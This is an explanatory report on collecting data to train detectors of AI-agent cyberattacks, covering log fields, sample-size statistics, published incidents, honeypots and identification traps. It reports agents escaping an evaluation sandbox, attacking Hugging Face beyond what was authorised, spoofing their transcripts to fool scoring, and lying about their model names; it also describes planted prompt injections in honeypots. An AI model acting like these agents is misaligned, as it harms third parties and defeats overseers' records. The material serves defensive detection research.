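A sensible arrangement is to store events, train the detector on sessions, and count attacks by intrusion. All sessions from one intrusion should go into either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the detector is tested on an attacker it was trained on. Intrusions from the same campaign should also stay in one set. If one operator attacks thirty companies with the same model and harness, the thirty intrusions have much in common, and the team can use the campaign field to group them.

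### A minimum record

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written with agencies in several other countries, lists baseline fields for a log entry, including an accurate timestamp, a device identifier, a session identifier, the user, the source and destination addresses, the command and a status code. The guidance covers event logging in general, so data for detecting agents needs some additions. This invented record describes the refused command from the attacking agent's trace, as a team that had staged the attack might store it.

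```
EVENT
  time          2026-10-07T02:14:19.482Z
  event ID      e-00417
  machine       billing-02
  session       s-031
  account       www-data
  process       cat, number 8841
  parents       bash 8790 < python3 8754 < web server 1120
  command       cat /opt/billing/.env
  result        failed, permission denied
  network flow  f-2209: 10.0.8.14 to billing-02, port 443

LABELS
  controller    agent
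  authority     outside
  malicious     yes
  technique     Credentials In Files (T1552.001), ATT&CK v20
  intrusion     i-07
  campaign      c-02
  evidence      staging record

STAGED RUN
  model         name, exact version, sampling settings
  harness       name, version, configuration
  prompt        full text, including descriptions of tools
  random seed   41
```

The time is in UTC, to the millisecond, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends. Synchronised clocks matter particularly for agents, whose commands may follow one another within seconds. If two machines' clocks differ by ten seconds, a login on the second can appear to come before the theft of the password it used.

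The centre's baseline omits process parentage, which is often the best evidence of who started a command. On Windows, Microsoft's monitoring tool Sysmon can supply much of it. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, Sysmon logs process creation, network connections and, if an administrator enables it, DNS lookups with the process that made each one. A team can then link a command to the program that launched it and to the remote service that program contacted.

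The result field is easy to overlook, but if the log omits a refusal, it is hard to tell an agent that changed its approach after being refused from a script that tried four files. The record should also distinguish "no connection" from "connection not recorded", because an investigator can draw conclusions only from the first.

The technique code comes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Each code needs a version number because the catalogue changes. In version 19, MITRE split the category "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Without the version number, a team that counts attacks by category would see "Defense Evasion" disappear in April 2026 and might mistake this for a change in attackers' habits. Version 20, released in October, adds techniques that focus on AI or that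 AI makes possible. An older recording may contain such a technique without a label for it.

For staged runs, the model and harness fields must allow multiple entries. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a campaign against the Mexican government that combined Claude Code with GPT-4.1, and they expect attackers to divide work among models and vendors more often. Storing the random seed, the number that starts a model's random choices, won't necessarily make a run repeatable, because tools, timeouts and remote services also vary, so the team should keep the full transcript of each run.

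None of the fields under "Labels" or "Staged run" may be used as input to the detector, since a real victim wouldn't have them. The machine name and session number are risky inputs too, because a classifier can use them as shortcuts.

A label of "malicious: no" can turn out to be wrong long after the recording. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that it can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. Each such label should therefore include the date of the decision, and the team should keep the raw logs so that it can correct the label.

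### Why thousands of events are not thousands of examples

Events from one intrusion resemble each other because they come from the same attacker, use the same tools and often involve the same machines. 100 events from one intrusion therefore provide less information about attacks in general than 100 events from different intrusions. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes the same effect in farm animals. Animals on one farm resemble each other more than animals picked at random from the whole country, so 100 animals from one farm give a smaller effective sample size than 100 from different farms.

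The standard formula converts the number of events into the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise estimate:

```
effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)
```

Here n is the total number of events, and m is the number of events in each intrusion. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ (rho), measures how strongly events from the same intrusion resemble each other in whatever the team is estimating. It equals the variance between intrusions divided by the total variance. Suppose the team is estimating the share of attack events that its detector flags. If the detector flags about the same share in every intrusion, ρ is close to 0 and each event counts almost as a separate example. If it flags everything in some intrusions and nothing in others, ρ is 1 and each intrusion counts as a single example.

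With 5 intrusions of 1,000 events each and ρ = 0.1, the calculation is:

```
5,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1)  =  5,000 / 100.9  ≈  50
```

The 5,000 events carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. Recording 10,000 events per intrusion would still give about 50, because the effective size can't exceed the number of intrusions divided by ρ. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) shows how the same limit affects medical trials with a fixed number of groups, such as villages or teams of midwives. If there are too few groups, a trial can't reach the precision it needs however many people each group contains. Recording more intrusions helps a great deal. If the same 5,000 events came from 50 intrusions of 100 events each, they would carry about as much information as 459 independent ones.

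Real intrusions also differ in length, which reduces the effective size further. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a version of the formula that replaces m with m̄(1 + CV²), where m̄ is the average number of events per intrusion and CV is the standard deviation of that number divided by its average. If four of the five intrusions have 250 events and the fifth has 4,000, CV is 1.5 and the effective size falls from about 50 to about 15. This version overstates the loss for most analyses that work with individual events, but one long intrusion can still dominate a dataset.

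The value of 0.1 is an assumption. In educational research, where the groups are classes or seminars, most values lie between 0 and 0.2, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. The correlation within an intrusion could well be higher, because one agent may produce all the events, whereas a class consists of different people. At ρ = 0.5, the 5,000 events are equivalent to only ten independent events. A team can estimate ρ from its own data, but five intrusions are too few for a reliable estimate.

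At ρ = 0.1, the effective size of 50 describes the precision of an average, but the data still contain only five distinct attackers. If all five used the same harness, none of the events shows how long another harness waits before it abandons a slow command. Any claim about new attackers therefore rests on a sample of at most five.

### How many attacks a test needs

Suppose a detector catches every attack in its test. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero, because a small test may happen to contain only attacks that it can catch. If the true miss rate is π and the attacks are independent, the chance of missing none of n attacks is (1 − π)^n. Here n counts attacks, not events. The highest miss rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

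```
(1 − π)^n = 0.05      so      π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

Carter and Woolson (2004) derived this bound in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* for early drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The bound gives the following values for a detector with a perfect test result.

| Independent attacks, none missed | True miss rate may still be |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 45% |
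| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A detector that misses 26 percent of attacks would still catch all ten in about one in twenty tests of ten attacks. Carter and Woolson repeat a warning from diagnostic medicine that a small study with no false negatives can make people unreasonably optimistic. The warning applies strongly to the five intrusions above. A detector that flagged all of their 5,000 events would look almost perfect, but that result would still be consistent with missing 45 percent of new intrusions.

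The team should decide what it wants to claim before working out how many attacks it needs. To claim a miss rate below 10 percent, it needs at least 29 independent test attacks and no misses. With 30 attacks, a single miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 9.5 to about 15 percent, so the team should plan for some spare attacks.

All of these figures assume independence, but repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in benchmarks where agents use tools to answer questions. They calculated that, with 400 trials, 100 tasks attempted 4 times each give a standard error 68 percent lower than 10 tasks attempted 40 times each, assuming that tasks vary five times as much as repeated attempts at one task. On one benchmark, they measured intra-cluster correlations from 0.304 to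 0.774, depending on the model and question difficulty.

Staged attacks may have different correlations, but a value of 0.5 illustrates how much repeating scenarios weakens the evidence. If a team runs 10 scenarios 30 times each, its 300 runs provide about as much information as 19 independent attacks. If the detector caught every attack, the result would support a miss rate of roughly 14 percent or less, instead of the 1 percent that 300 independent attacks would support. With the same budget, the team would learn more by running many combinations of objective, network, model and harness a few times each.

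The bound applies only to test attacks, and no similar formula gives the number needed for training. A team can estimate that number by training the detector on 5, 10, 20 and then 40 intrusions and testing each version on the same separate set. If the miss rate is still falling at 40, more attacks of the same kind are worth collecting. If it stopped falling at 10, the team should look for different attacks or better records. Because the team used these results to choose the training size, the final test needs intrusions that were not part of the experiment.

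## What published incidents supply

Real intrusions are the most realistic attacks a team could collect, and companies have publicly described several agentic ones since November 2025. The more detailed a description is, the more useful it is. Raw logs can train a detector, a full sequence of steps can become a test case, and a general outline can at most suggest a detection rule.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a data source

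The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which Elastic later matched to its own rules. It began while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet. On July 8 they got out through a flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. The *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, gives OpenAI's account.

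The agents took over a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, and used it as an outside base. They also found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Early on July 11 they uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face production server return its secrets, and that afternoon they ran their first command on a production server. They then ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, entered the company's private network and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

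METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

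No single organisation held all the records.

| Organisation | Records it held or examined |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Transcripts of the agents' runs, the message board, and alerts and logs from its research network |
| Hugging Face | Logs from its own servers, containers and programming interface, plus agent logs recovered from the Modal sandbox |
| An unnamed storage service | Files and stolen credentials that agents had stored in a user's account |
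| METR | About 1.2 million message-board entries and 1,300 transcripts, which its investigators studied at OpenAI |

Hugging Face built much of its timeline from agent logs that its staff found in the Modal sandbox while stopping the intrusion. They then matched the commands in the logs to the company's own records. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary, with a total of about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters.

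The staff also needed a language model to read that much material. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial models refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

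The 17,600 actions are not 17,600 entries in Hugging Face's logs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts:

| Date | Reconstructed actions | Main activity |
|---|---:|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escape from the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and networks |
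| July 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

The agents took 28 percent of their actions in the first two days and did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until the third. A detector running there could not have recorded those early actions, so a team that trained a detector on all 17,600 would include many that no victim's detector could record.

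### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Published accounts tend to leave such failures out. OpenAI's report ends with a table of about 70 events, timed to the minute, and most of them are successful steps. A detector trained on that table would have few examples of an attacker's mistakes to learn from.

The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when each action took place. METR estimated the missing times and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

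In about 7 percent of them, the agents had tampered with the record, having found a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind, though it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to fool the program that they believed would score them, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to fool human investigators. A team that stages its own attacks therefore can't rely on a transcript alone to prove what happened on a machine, and should compare it with endpoint logs that the agent can't alter.

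Language models also did much of the labelling. METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, and they report that it made errors they did not catch for some time. One analysis left out a large amount of data. Hugging Face used a different model for the same kind of work. A team that received either set of labels would need people to check a random sample before training or scoring a detector with the labels.

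Accounts of the incident also disagree on details that a dataset would have to settle. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach follows Hugging Face's timeline and puts the agents' first command with full administrator rights on an outside sandbox at 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI's table puts the first confirmed access of this kind at 11:34. The difference may only reflect which logs each company had, but using the earlier time would add more than seven hours to any measurement of how long a detector took to raise the alarm.

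Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. This disagreement affects the "objective" used to define a run, but not whether the activity was malicious.

### What the alerts add

The incident also produced a small record of how real monitoring performed. On June 27 a tool at OpenAI raised an alert on a port sweep, in which software tries many network connections to see which services respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A second alert came on July 5, after the agents' traffic had made the package service unavailable. Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator access. They rebuilt the service, but neither response prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

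If OpenAI had been building a dataset in June, it could easily have labelled the port sweep as not malicious, because the sweep came from an approved test. It would have had to reverse that label after the later investigation. It could just as easily have filled in the authority field incorrectly, because it had authorised the test but not what the agents did during it.

The third alert, on July 19, concerned unusual use of accounts in OpenAI's own network. It led investigators to the Hugging Face attack only after they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

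Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals flagged the compromise. Its disclosure omits the time of the first alert, so outsiders can't calculate the detection delay. *SEC536*, a course page from the security training organisation SANS, adds that the individual probes were too weak to trigger an escalation. This supports scoring groups of events instead of single ones, but nobody outside Hugging Face can measure how many false alarms that would cause without the company's telemetry from harmless activity.

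OpenAI claims that the monitoring it now runs on its models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It expanded that monitoring in response to this incident, so the claim describes performance on a case OpenAI already knew about. Most victims could not use this method because they can't read an attacking agent's reasoning.

Even with complete logs, the intrusion would count as only one independent attack, because the 700 agents shared tools, credentials and a target. Under the formula in the previous section, with ρ = 0.1, the 17,600 actions would carry about as much information as ten independent actions. A detector that caught this attack could still miss up to 95 percent of other attacks.

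### Cases known from one side

In November 2025, Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002, the campaign described in the first section, which targeted about thirty organisations. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an unsigned wiki entry, attributes the campaign to a China-linked group that used Claude Code. Anthropic could observe the campaign because the attackers used its model. Such a provider has the agent's side of the attack but not the victims' process, login and network logs.

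Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report contained no technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses or file fingerprints, so other companies couldn't search their own logs for the same group. Outsiders also couldn't check the estimate that agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The complaint is fair, but indicators alone wouldn't have helped a classifier much, since an attacker can quickly replace an address or a file. Timestamped commands matched to the victims' logs would have been far more useful.

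The same wiki entry describes a seven-week campaign in which one operator used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets. Gambit Security disclosed the campaign after recovering materials from the attacker. Such materials can show which models and prompts an attacker used, but turning them into training examples also requires the victims' logs.

The cloud security vendor Sysdig reported an intrusion on May 10, 2026 that started from an internet-facing marimo notebook, a tool for running Python code in a browser. Sysdig concluded that a language model chose the later steps in real time instead of following a prepared script. The whole attack took less than an hour, and copying an internal database took less than two minutes. A detector that waits for ten minutes of inactivity before scoring a session would have reported the theft too late.

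The attacker also sent 12 requests to a cloud provider from 11 addresses in 22 seconds. A rule that counts requests per address would have counted at most two from any one of them. A better idea is to count the addresses that use one account in a short time, but some legitimate cloud services also change addresses often, so a team would have to test this rule on harmless traffic first.

Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes a second Sysdig case, from May 29, in which an agent entered through the same kind of notebook and broke out of its container. The two cases share an entry point and are less than three weeks apart, so a team should keep them in the same set unless it has evidence that different operators were responsible.

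Unit 42's account of the DeepSeek agent that gave up on Langflow shows how an agent chooses its targets, which is useful for designing a staged attack. But the agent failed to break in, so the account contains nothing about behaviour inside a network. Unit 42's ransomware case does cover activity inside the victim's systems, but only in outline.

| Incident | Who saw it | What they released | Raw telemetry public? | Best use |
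|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Model provider | Narrative report | None found | Ideas for rules |
| Mexican government breach | Security company, from attacker materials | Account of the campaign | None found | Ideas for rules |
| Sysdig, May 10 | Security company | Attack stages and some timings | None found | Ideas for rules, outline of a test case |
| Sysdig, May 29 | Security company | Attack stages | None found | Outline of a test case |
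| Hugging Face | Victim and model provider | Timeline, event table and analysis of transcripts | None found | Detailed test case, once a team has re-created it |
| Unit 42, ransomware | Incident responders | Outline and table of techniques | None found | Ideas for rules |
| Unit 42, DeepSeek agent | Researchers, from exposed files | Account of the agent's decisions | None found | Design of a staged attack |

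A team cannot train a classifier on any of these cases as published. It could ask a language model to invent logs that fit the written accounts, but the result would be synthetic data.

Raw logs do exist for a narrower threat. Splunk's *Hugging Face*, which is unrelated to the July intrusion, provides a log file for LAMEHUG, malware that queries a language model while it runs. Security teams can replay the file through their own systems to test a rule on DNS lookups of AI platforms. This helps confirm that the rule still works after a change, but one file provides little information about other attackers.

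### Why published cases mislead

Selection bias makes published cases systematically different from intrusions as a whole, because an intrusion is published only if somebody notices it and chooses to describe it.

Suppose there were 100 noisy intrusions and 100 quiet ones. Defenders noticed and published 60 of the noisy ones but only 10 of the quiet ones. A detector catches 90 percent of noisy intrusions and 20 percent of quiet ones.

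```
Published cases:   (0.9 × 60  + 0.2 × 10)  / 70   =  80%
All intrusions:    (0.9 × 100 + 0.2 × 100) / 200  =  55%
```

The published cases make the detector look much better than it is, even if every label is correct. If the team knew the chance of publication for each kind of intrusion, it could correct the result by giving each quiet case six times the weight of a noisy one. But nobody knows these chances, because nobody can count the intrusions that went unnoticed. As with label shift, weighting also can't make up for a kind of attack that is missing from the data.

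The known cases suggest several sources of this bias. The agents in the July incident were noisy enough to bring down an internal service. Anthropic saw GTG-1002 because the attackers ran it on a monitored model, and it would not have seen a group running an open-weight model on its own computers that way. Unit 42 could read the DeepSeek agent's logs only because the agent exposed them by mistake. Both Sysdig cases involve the same notebook software, which may reflect where Sysdig was looking as much as what attackers prefer.

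An incident is also a biased test of the detector that found it. Hugging Face's alert system found the July intrusion, so that intrusion can't fairly show how often the system misses attacks.

As a partial remedy, a team that discovers one intrusion should search its older records for related activity and keep what it finds, including activity that caused no damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. The company's review of its older logs found that agents had reached the internet through the package service by May 26, and that others had used exposed credentials to create a Hugging Face repository the same day. An internal team had seen some of the May activity, but the incident-response leaders did not understand its significance until much later. Events like these are especially useful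 for testing because the existing alarms did not stop the agents.

These cases may still not represent all attackers. The July agents came from an evaluation with reduced safeguards and were pursuing a test score. A criminal group might tell its agents to move slowly and avoid failed logins, and OpenAI's logs would not contain an example of that.

### Could companies share more?

Two proposals address the shortage. One is an alert standard that would let AI agent providers send warnings in a common format when they see their models attacking somebody. The other is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, where providers and defenders would share information about agentic attacks.

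The Hugging Face case suggests how a shared alert format could help. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, and the two companies did not connect their investigations until July 20. By then both had records of the same stolen credentials and storage account, and Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the hostname of OpenAI's package service. If Hugging Face had that hostname earlier, a warning to OpenAI might have saved several days. An alert standard should therefore let victims warn providers as well as providers warn victims.

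Such alerts would help companies respond, but they would contain too little to train a detector. An exchange could collect the underlying logs, but victims would have the same confidentiality concerns that keep them from publishing the logs, which may also contain working credentials. Hugging Face saw keeping the attacker's data inside the company as an advantage of running its own model. METR got access to more than a thousand full transcripts, but its investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

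An exchange could test detectors without publishing the logs by letting outsiders send their detectors to the company that holds the data. The company would run each detector and return only the number of attacks it caught and its false-positive rate. Outsiders would have to trust the company's labels, and a detector's makers could not examine individual misses.

Liability is a separate obstacle to sharing incident data. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law. A company that might be prosecuted has a reason to release as little as possible, and a voluntary exchange would not change that. Legal protection for shared logs or a duty to report might help.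 METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. This would preserve more evidence, but would not by itself make it available to people who build detectors.

The lack of a common format is, in principle, the easiest of the three problems to solve. But a standard can't restore times that the July transcripts never stored, so companies would have to adopt it before an attack. A useful first version could record only each action, its time, account and result, and an identifier that links the provider's record to the victim's. A team could then compare what the agent did with what the victim's logs kept of it, which isn't possible with any of the cases published so far.

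## Recording attackers with honeypots

A team that can't get victims' logs can record attackers itself by running a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users. Every visit is suspect, so the data needs less labelling than logs from a working server, where somebody has to separate an intruder's commands from those of the staff. Tracebit argues that the same alert catches a person or an agent, because nobody is authorised to touch a resource with no legitimate use.

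A suspect visit isn't always an attack. Search engines for internet-connected devices, such as Shodan and Censys, constantly survey public addresses to see which services respond. If a team labelled all these visits as attacks, its detector could learn to treat a single connection as an intrusion. The team can avoid this by entering "malicious: yes" only when a visitor does something that a survey doesn't need, such as guessing passwords or running commands after logging in.

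The controller field is harder to fill in, because people, scripts and agents all visit decoys. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the visitors themselves. *FP-Agent* (2026) set up a decoy website and had seven browsing agents and a group of people book flights, shop and use a forum there. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the people and from each other. But these visitors did harmless tasks in a browser, and researchers don't know in advance whether a real attacker is a person, a script or an agent.

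### Decoys outside and inside the network

An internet-facing decoy receives a lot of traffic because anyone can reach it. Most of this traffic shows only the first steps of an attack, such as scans and password guesses.

Companies also place decoys inside their networks. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes Tracebit's decoys, which are fake resources and credentials that raise an alarm when an attacker targets them. An attacker who finds one has usually already got past the outer defences, so the recording covers activity inside the network, the stage that matters most here. The company's real endpoint and login records can then show how the attacker got there. Decoys like these produce little data, because a company that suffers one intrusion a year can record at most one.

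Internal decoys also get harmless visits. The authorised agent in the invented trace searched every file under `/opt/billing` for a database password, and it would have opened a decoy file there too. Backup jobs and the company's own security scanners could do the same. The team therefore has to check which account made each visit, and why, before labelling it. The harmless visits are worth keeping because they show authorised agents doing something that looks like an attack.

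Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that organisations already running honeypots start collecting data on agents. This should cost less than building a new network of decoys, because the servers and addresses are already in place. They also want governments and philanthropists to fund public research into honeypots designed for agents. Much of the money for such a honeypot would probably go to design and upkeep, since a decoy that fools one generation of models may not fool the next.

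### A few agents among millions of visits

Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI systems, introduced its *LLM Agent Honeypot* in October 2024. Reworr and Volkov adapted Cowrie, an open-source program that imitates a server's remote login service. They ran it on ten internet addresses in several countries, gave it domain names that suggested government or defence systems, and made sure Shodan and Censys listed it.

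They then hid prompt injections, which are instructions meant to redirect a language model, in the login banner, the output of common commands and some of the files. One injection described a secret command, `cat8193`, that needed the name of the first US president. An ordinary script would ignore this, but an agent might run `cat8193 /Washington`. The server then returned a request for a poem about the visitor's original purpose, which they hoped would reveal its operator's instructions.

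Since a person could also follow these instructions, Reworr and Volkov added a speed test. Their own agents, running on GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, which is too fast for a person to read and type. Speed alone could not identify an agent, because most ordinary bots were just as fast. Reworr and Volkov call a visitor that follows an injection a "potential" agent, and one that also responds quickly a "confirmed" agent. One visitor followed the injections but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and they thought it was probably a person.

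*Hunting for AI Hackers* reports that after three months, the honeypot had recorded 7,584,034 attempts, seven potential agents and one confirmed agent. In December 2025, the public dashboard of the *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones, or about one confirmed agent for every 5.5 million interactions.

Even the 14 potential agents may represent only a few attackers. They came from seven addresses, and ten of them came from just three. Two of those three addresses differ only in their last digits, so one operator may have used both. None of the ten passed the speed test. The three confirmed agents each came from a different address. At a rate of three confirmed agents in roughly 14 months, a honeypot of this size would need almost 12 years to collect the 30 independent attacks that a modest test requires. Agentic attacks have probably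 become more common since then, but it would be hard to plan a dataset around that rate.

The counts don't show how many agents attacked the honeypot, because an agent that ignored the injections would have looked like an ordinary bot. The speed test may also miss newer agents. In the run by Pasquini and colleagues (see the first section), the agent sent its first pieces of text three to nine seconds apart, so a cut-off near 1.7 seconds would have classed it as a person.

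Injections have become less reliable too. Pasquini and colleagues tested one on five recent models, asking each to report its name to a web address on the server. In 30 runs, no agent gave its real name. The agents sent something to the address 27 times, mostly empty messages or placeholders, so an injection may still show that a visitor can follow written instructions. In the 21 of these runs whose reasoning the researchers analysed, every agent recognised the text as a prompt injection.

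### Two cases with different evidence

Candela's *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild* reports one case from a decoy website built with Beelzebub, an open-source honeypot framework. Within hours, the site received 58 requests over 19 minutes from one exit point of the Tor anonymity network. The visitor switched between several tools, extracted fake credentials from comments in the page's code, sent requests in bursts and changed its strategy partway through.

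Candela's conclusion that the visitor was an AI agent is plausible, but he inferred it from behaviour, and a person using a few scripts might have left a similar record. Many people also share each Tor exit point, so activity from one address may come from more than one visitor. Under the labelling rules set out earlier, the controller field should be "unknown", with Candela's judgement stored separately as a note.

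Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* (2026) describes a case from the security company's decoy AI services, in which an attacker configured Strix, an AI agent for security testing, to run on hijacked infrastructure and attack outsiders. A known agent's configuration is much better evidence than the timing of its requests. However, the decoy records the attacker's side, and the victims hold the telemetry that a detector would need. An operator who sees such an attack also has to stop it, because the targets are real.

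### Services that make an agent write

Pasquini and colleagues developed decoys called shibboleth traps, which don't depend on injections. Each trap is a working service that releases a fake reward, such as login keys, only after the visitor supplies information. The name comes from the biblical story in which people gave themselves away by how they pronounced a word.

One trap uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to connect to tools, and appears to hold the keys for a set of electrical substations. To open a session, an agent must name the model it runs on, supposedly so the server can send work to that model. The trap rejects obvious placeholders and the names of retired models. To get the keys, the agent must then write an operator-log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note.

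The model names that agents declare are useful but not always true. In 32 percent of runs across three traps, the agent gave at least one false name. An agent running Grok-4.6 gave 69 different names in 123 opening messages, and only one of the 69 was its model's exact name. False names were usually those of retired models, so they are easy to list in advance. Pasquini and colleagues take the first well-formed name that is not on their list. This identified the right model in 89 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent when taking the first name given.

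If the agent gives no acceptable name, a classifier compares its writing with samples from known models. The experiment covered 15 models, mostly in three harnesses, with seven kinds of attack task. Pasquini and colleagues also trained the classifier on all but one harness or one kind of task at a time, then tested it on the one left out.

| Evidence used | MCP trap | Change-request trap |
|---|---:|---:|
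| Declared name only | 88% | 90% |
| Writing only | 36–45% | 51–54% |
| Both | 90–91% | 92% |

The ranges cover the different ways of dividing the runs. Classifying by writing alone does far better than random guessing, which would be right about 7 percent of the time, but the declared name accounts for most of the 90 percent. The combined result is therefore stable across harnesses and tasks more because the agents are willing to name their model than because the classifier can recognise their writing.

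These figures may also be somewhat optimistic. Although Pasquini and colleagues kept each test run out of the classifier's training data, the traps had already been adjusted to some of the models under test. Claude Opus 5 wrote and revised the traps using feedback from simulated attacks and interviews with the attacking agents, which were drawn from the same 15 models in the results.

### Identifying the harness

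A separate trap identifies the harness from the traces described in the first section, starting with masked credentials. The trap imitates a system for updating a fleet of servers. Its log contains three fake credentials, and harnesses differ in which ones they mask.

| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | whole | masked | whole | whole |
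| Two-part token | masked | whole | whole | whole |
| Three-part token | masked | masked | whole | whole |

Every harness shows the model at least one complete credential, so the agent can always continue. If the agent uses the complete two-part token, the harness probably isn't Hermes Agent. If it uses the complete three-part token, only OpenCode and Claude Code remain. The trap then leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the caller gives up or moves on. It also checks whether the agent's requests overlap.

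Pasquini and colleagues read the source code of about twenty harnesses and wrote the rules before the test. The rules identified the right one of four harnesses in 92 percent of runs. In 44 percent of runs, the evidence clearly indicated one harness, and that identification was always correct. Most of the other correct identifications relied on weaker evidence, such as time limits or parallel requests, which can come from the model instead of the harness. Three of the six errors came from sessions too short for any rule to identify a harness. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran in Claude Code, so the test can't fully separate the effects of that model from those of its harness.

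### Agents told to hide their identity

An attacker who knows about these traps can tell an agent to lie. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on one task by telling six models never to reveal their identity and to give the name of another real model instead. The agents gave the false name in 92 percent of runs. The accuracy of identifying models by their declared names fell from 95 to 8 percent. The combined method's accuracy fell just as far because it uses the declared name whenever that name is acceptable.

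Accuracy based on writing fell much less, from 81 to 77 percent. Both figures are higher than those in the main experiment, but they cover fewer models and a single task. The instructions concerned only the agent's name. An attacker could also ask for a different writing style, which the experiment did not test.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest accepting the model name an agent declares only if they already have writing samples from that model. This check would have raised accuracy to 79 percent on agents that gave false names, but only because those names belonged to models outside their collection. An attacker who gave the name of a model in the collection would pass the check.

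The stricter rule would also prevent naming a model that nobody has sampled. The writing classifier can only identify models it has samples from, so the small internet deployment that recorded DeepSeek-V4.1 must have taken that label from the agent's own claim.

### Why a simple comparison carried over to new models

The writing classifier has very little to learn. It breaks each text into fragments of two to five characters and gives more weight to fragments that few texts contain. Averaging the results for all the texts in a run produces a list of numbers, f, called the run's fingerprint. Each known model has a template, T, which is the average fingerprint of a few of its earlier runs. The classifier subtracts the overall average, μ, from both and picks the model whose template points in the most similar direction:

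```
chosen model = the model m with the highest  cos(f − μ, T_m − μ)
```

The subtraction matters because the trap makes every agent write about the same subject. For example, a fingerprint might have three numbers that measure the use of "deploy", "verified" and "confirmed".

```
Template of model A     (10, 1.0, 0.0)
Template of model B     (10, 0.0, 1.0)
Average, μ              (10, 0.5, 0.5)
New run, f              (10, 0.8, 0.1)

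Similarity before subtracting μ:    A 0.9998    B  0.993
Similarity after subtracting μ:     A 0.99      B −0.99
```

Before the subtraction, the word that everyone uses hides the difference between the models. Afterwards, the new run clearly resembles model A.

Pasquini and colleagues also tried more complex methods, including one trained to detect whether two texts came from the same model. These methods did no better than the templates on the models used for training, and they did worse on new models. A likely reason is that a trained classifier relies on the features that separate its training models and can discard others that would distinguish a later model. Templates keep all the fragments, and adding a model takes only a few recorded attacks and no retraining. Pasquini and colleagues give no numbers for this comparison, so the size of the templates' advantage is unclear.

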